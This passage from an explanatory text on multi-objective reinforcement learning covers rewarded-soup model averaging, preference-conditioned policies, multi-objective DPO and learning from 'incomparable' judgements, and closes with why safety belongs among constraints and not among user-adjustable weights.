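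In their example, the utility is twice the first score minus the product of the other two. One action leads to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Both outcomes have a utility of 14 − 5, or 9, but their average, (7, −3, −3), has a utility of only 5. A second action always gives (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7, so the algorithm ranks it higher. Of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less, only one ended with the first action, which is better.

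The same error can occur when nothing in the environment is random. Suppose the first action leads to a second choice, between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1). The two are equally good, so the algorithm picks between them at random and again learns the misleading average. Always breaking ties the same way prevented the error in almost 30% of all trials. Errors remained because the preferred action can also change while the estimates are settling. When Vamplew and colleagues removed the tie by lowering one score by 0.0001, almost every trial succeeded.

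They found that non-linear utilities also make overestimation more harmful. In one test, a submarine collects treasure, and the utility counts the treasure only if the trip takes no more than 13 steps. A 14-step trip that collects 18.5 units ranks eighth out of ten. If the algorithm overestimates every score by 2.5, that trip seems to meet the limit and ranks first. Under a weighted sum, the same overestimate would leave the ranking unchanged.

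GRPO avoids this kind of interference when the developer applies the utility to each finished response, because it doesn't store a list of average future scores. It still has the threshold problem, because an evaluator that scores every answer slightly too high can make unsafe answers pass a safety threshold.

### Averaging separately trained models

The simplest way to produce a set of policies is to repeat training with different weights. Trying every combination of weights in steps of 10 percentage points takes 11 runs for two scores, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

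Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, need only one run per score. They start every run from the same model, train each copy on a different reward, and then average the copies' parameters. For two copies with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the new model is

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

The developer can try many values of λ on sample prompts without further training.

As with WARM's averaged reward models, this works because the copies share their pretraining and stay similar. Rame and colleagues found that the averaged model scored at least as high as the average of the specialists' scores, weighted the same way. An equal blend of two specialists therefore did at least as well on average as picking one of them at random. Unlike random picking, the blend is a single model that can write answers with some of both specialists' qualities.

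They tested this on LLaMA-7B by training it to summarise text, with one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They compared the resulting fronts by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. On news articles, the averaged models scored 0.367, and models trained separately for each weighting scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging the models from two runs therefore recovered nearly the same front as a series of runs that took much more compute.

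These were favourable conditions, since a summary can be both complete and accurate. In most of the other language tasks, the reward models conflicted even less because they all judged whether an answer was adequate. If rewards conflict more sharply, training on one of them alone could produce a model that is no use in a blend. When Lu and Jiang trained a model on conciseness alone, it ended up giving two-token answers and no correct solutions. Blending such a model with one that is good at mathematics may not produce a model that solves problems both correctly and concisely.

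### Policies that take the weights as input

A developer can also train one policy that receives the weights along with the task. Friedman and Fontaine (2018) did this in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated particle that had to reach a target quickly without using much fuel. After each step, their algorithm stored the experience several times with different weights, so the policy learned about several trade-offs from a single movement.

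A user could change the priorities without retraining the policy, and the particle would travel faster or save fuel to match. The policy was only approximately right. The best way to save fuel was to accelerate, coast and then brake, but the policy learned to accelerate more gently. When all the weight was on fuel, the particle should have stayed still, but it kept drifting.

One network must produce sensible behaviour for every weighting, which is difficult if a tiny change in the weights requires a completely different policy. This can happen with weighted sums. For example, if the achievable averages form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a small shift past equal weights moves the best policy from one end to the other.

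Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule, which judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall:

u = −τ × log(sum over scores of exp(wₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ))

In this formula, fₖ is the policy's average on score k, wₖ is its weight, Iₖ is a target at least as high as any policy can reach, and τ controls the smoothing. When τ is very small, only the largest weighted shortfall matters. On the straight line, with targets of 1 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best point is then about (0.7, 0.3), where both weighted shortfalls are 0.21. A small change in the weights moves this point only slightly along the line.

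They proved that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, each set of positive weights leads to exactly one list of average scores. That list is Pareto optimal and changes smoothly with the weights, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. Every point on the Pareto front is best for some weights. The proofs don't cover the neural network they used in practice, but it had the best average rank among recent methods on eight simulated tasks. The ranking used hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of policies dominates. None of the tasks involved language models. The method maximises the utility of average scores, so it can favour a gamble that someone using the policy only once would reject.

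In 2024, Rui Yang and colleagues introduced Rewards-in-Context for language models. They write the desired scores into the prompt and train the model to imitate responses that earned those scores. They reported that this took about a tenth of the computing time of multi-objective reinforcement learning. The method relies on the model having seen similar combinations of scores, so asking for a combination that no training response achieved may have little effect.

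### Preference optimisation with several qualities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage. It relies on the same formula as Lu and Jiang's idealised update, with the reference model as the starting point and a KL penalty of strength β:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt is therefore β times the difference in their log(π/π_ref). DPO substitutes this expression into the usual formula for fitting a reward model, so fitting the comparisons trains the policy directly.

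Zhou and colleagues extended DPO to several qualities in 2023. For two qualities with weights w₁ and w₂, the best policy satisfies

β × Δlog(π/π_ref) = w₁Δr₁ + w₂Δr₂

where Δ is the difference between two responses. The developer first trains a reward model for r₂, then solves the equation for Δr₁ and trains the policy to predict the comparisons for the first quality.

For example, suppose answer A scores 1 point higher than B for correctness and 2 points lower for brevity. With equal weights of 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.5. If β is also 0.5, training should raise the ratio of B's probability to A's to about 2.7 times its value under the reference model, even though the annotators found A more correct.

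Each new set of weights needs another run, as with repeated reinforcement learning, but each run takes less computation because the policy doesn't have to generate new responses during training. Zhou and colleagues reported results as good as or better than those of existing methods, with about a third of the computation of multi-objective reinforcement learning. However, no evaluator scores what the new policy generates, so training may not correct a recurring fault that is absent from the comparisons.

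The KL penalty also makes the best policy change smoothly with the weights, as the formula for π shows. But this smoothness doesn't create a preference for balance, because the reward in that formula is still a weighted sum.

### Learning from responses that people cannot rank

All these methods start with separate rewards or separate comparisons for each quality. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (July 2026), Drago, Mussi and colleagues ask whether a developer could recover several rewards from overall comparisons. They let a person comparing two options prefer either one, call them equal or call them incomparable. Allowing the last answer drops the completeness axiom, and the answer is evidence that the options involve a conflict between qualities.

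In their model, the sum of the differences between the options' hidden scores determines how strongly the person leans towards one option, and the spread of those differences determines how likely the person is to answer "incomparable". With one choice of settings, an option that is 2 points better on both of two qualities is preferred 73% of the time. If it is 2 points better on one and 2 points worse on the other, the person answers "incomparable" 66% of the time.

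With two qualities, the sum and spread are enough to work out both differences, except for which quality is which and how large the conflict is relative to the total. With three, they are not enough. Differences of (3, 0, 0) and about (2.73, −0.73, 1) have the same sum and spread, so the model predicts the same answers for both, even though the option is worse on one quality in the second case and on none in the first. Drago and colleagues proved that for three or more qualities, infinitely many different sets of rewards usually fit the comparisons equally well, so more data of the same kind won't separate them.

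The comparisons still always identify the total reward. When there are two qualities, the policies obtained from the learned rewards are Pareto optimal under the true rewards, at least for weights that are not at the extremes, but they may not cover the whole Pareto front. The fitting problem can also have several local solutions, and a standard algorithm may find a poor one. These results are theoretical, with a small grid-world illustration, and they assume that people answer "incomparable" because qualities conflict. A person might also give that answer because the question is unclear.

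A developer therefore can't learn three rewards from overall comparisons and assume that one of them represents safety. Someone must still collect judgements about safety specifically.

### Who may set the weights

Offering several policies helps only if someone can choose well among them. A user who doesn't know the scales of the scores can't easily interpret a weight of 0.3 on brevity, so it is usually better to show what each policy writes. Showing this becomes harder with more qualities, because the number of undominated policies typically grows exponentially. Hayes and colleagues describe an alternative in which the user compares a few pairs of outcomes and the system estimates a utility function from the answers.

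The user may also be the wrong person to choose the trade-off. Rame and colleagues argue that selecting it after training is fairer and more transparent than having engineers fix it for everybody. This is convincing for brevity or tone, which mainly affect the reader, but much less so for harmlessness, because a user who wants help hurting someone else would set its weight to zero. With averaged models, the developer may even have produced a specialist that never trained on harmlessness, and anyone who obtains its parameters can use it without averaging it with the others.

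Some qualities should therefore be constraints instead of adjustable weights. Roijers and colleagues treat any policy that breaks a constraint as worse than every policy that meets all the constraints, whatever its other scores. A developer can remove unsafe policies from the set before users see it. A minimum weight on safety protects users less, because it ensures that safety counts but doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

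With averaged models, the developer could train every specialist on safety as well as its own quality and check that each one meets the required safety level. If averaged models score at least as well as the weighted average of their specialists' scores, as they did in the experiments, they all meet that level too. However, this ensures only that they are safe enough on average. Hayes and colleagues describe a reservoir policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and flooding the town below. They would exclude it however good its other outcomes were, but a minimum average safety score could allow it.
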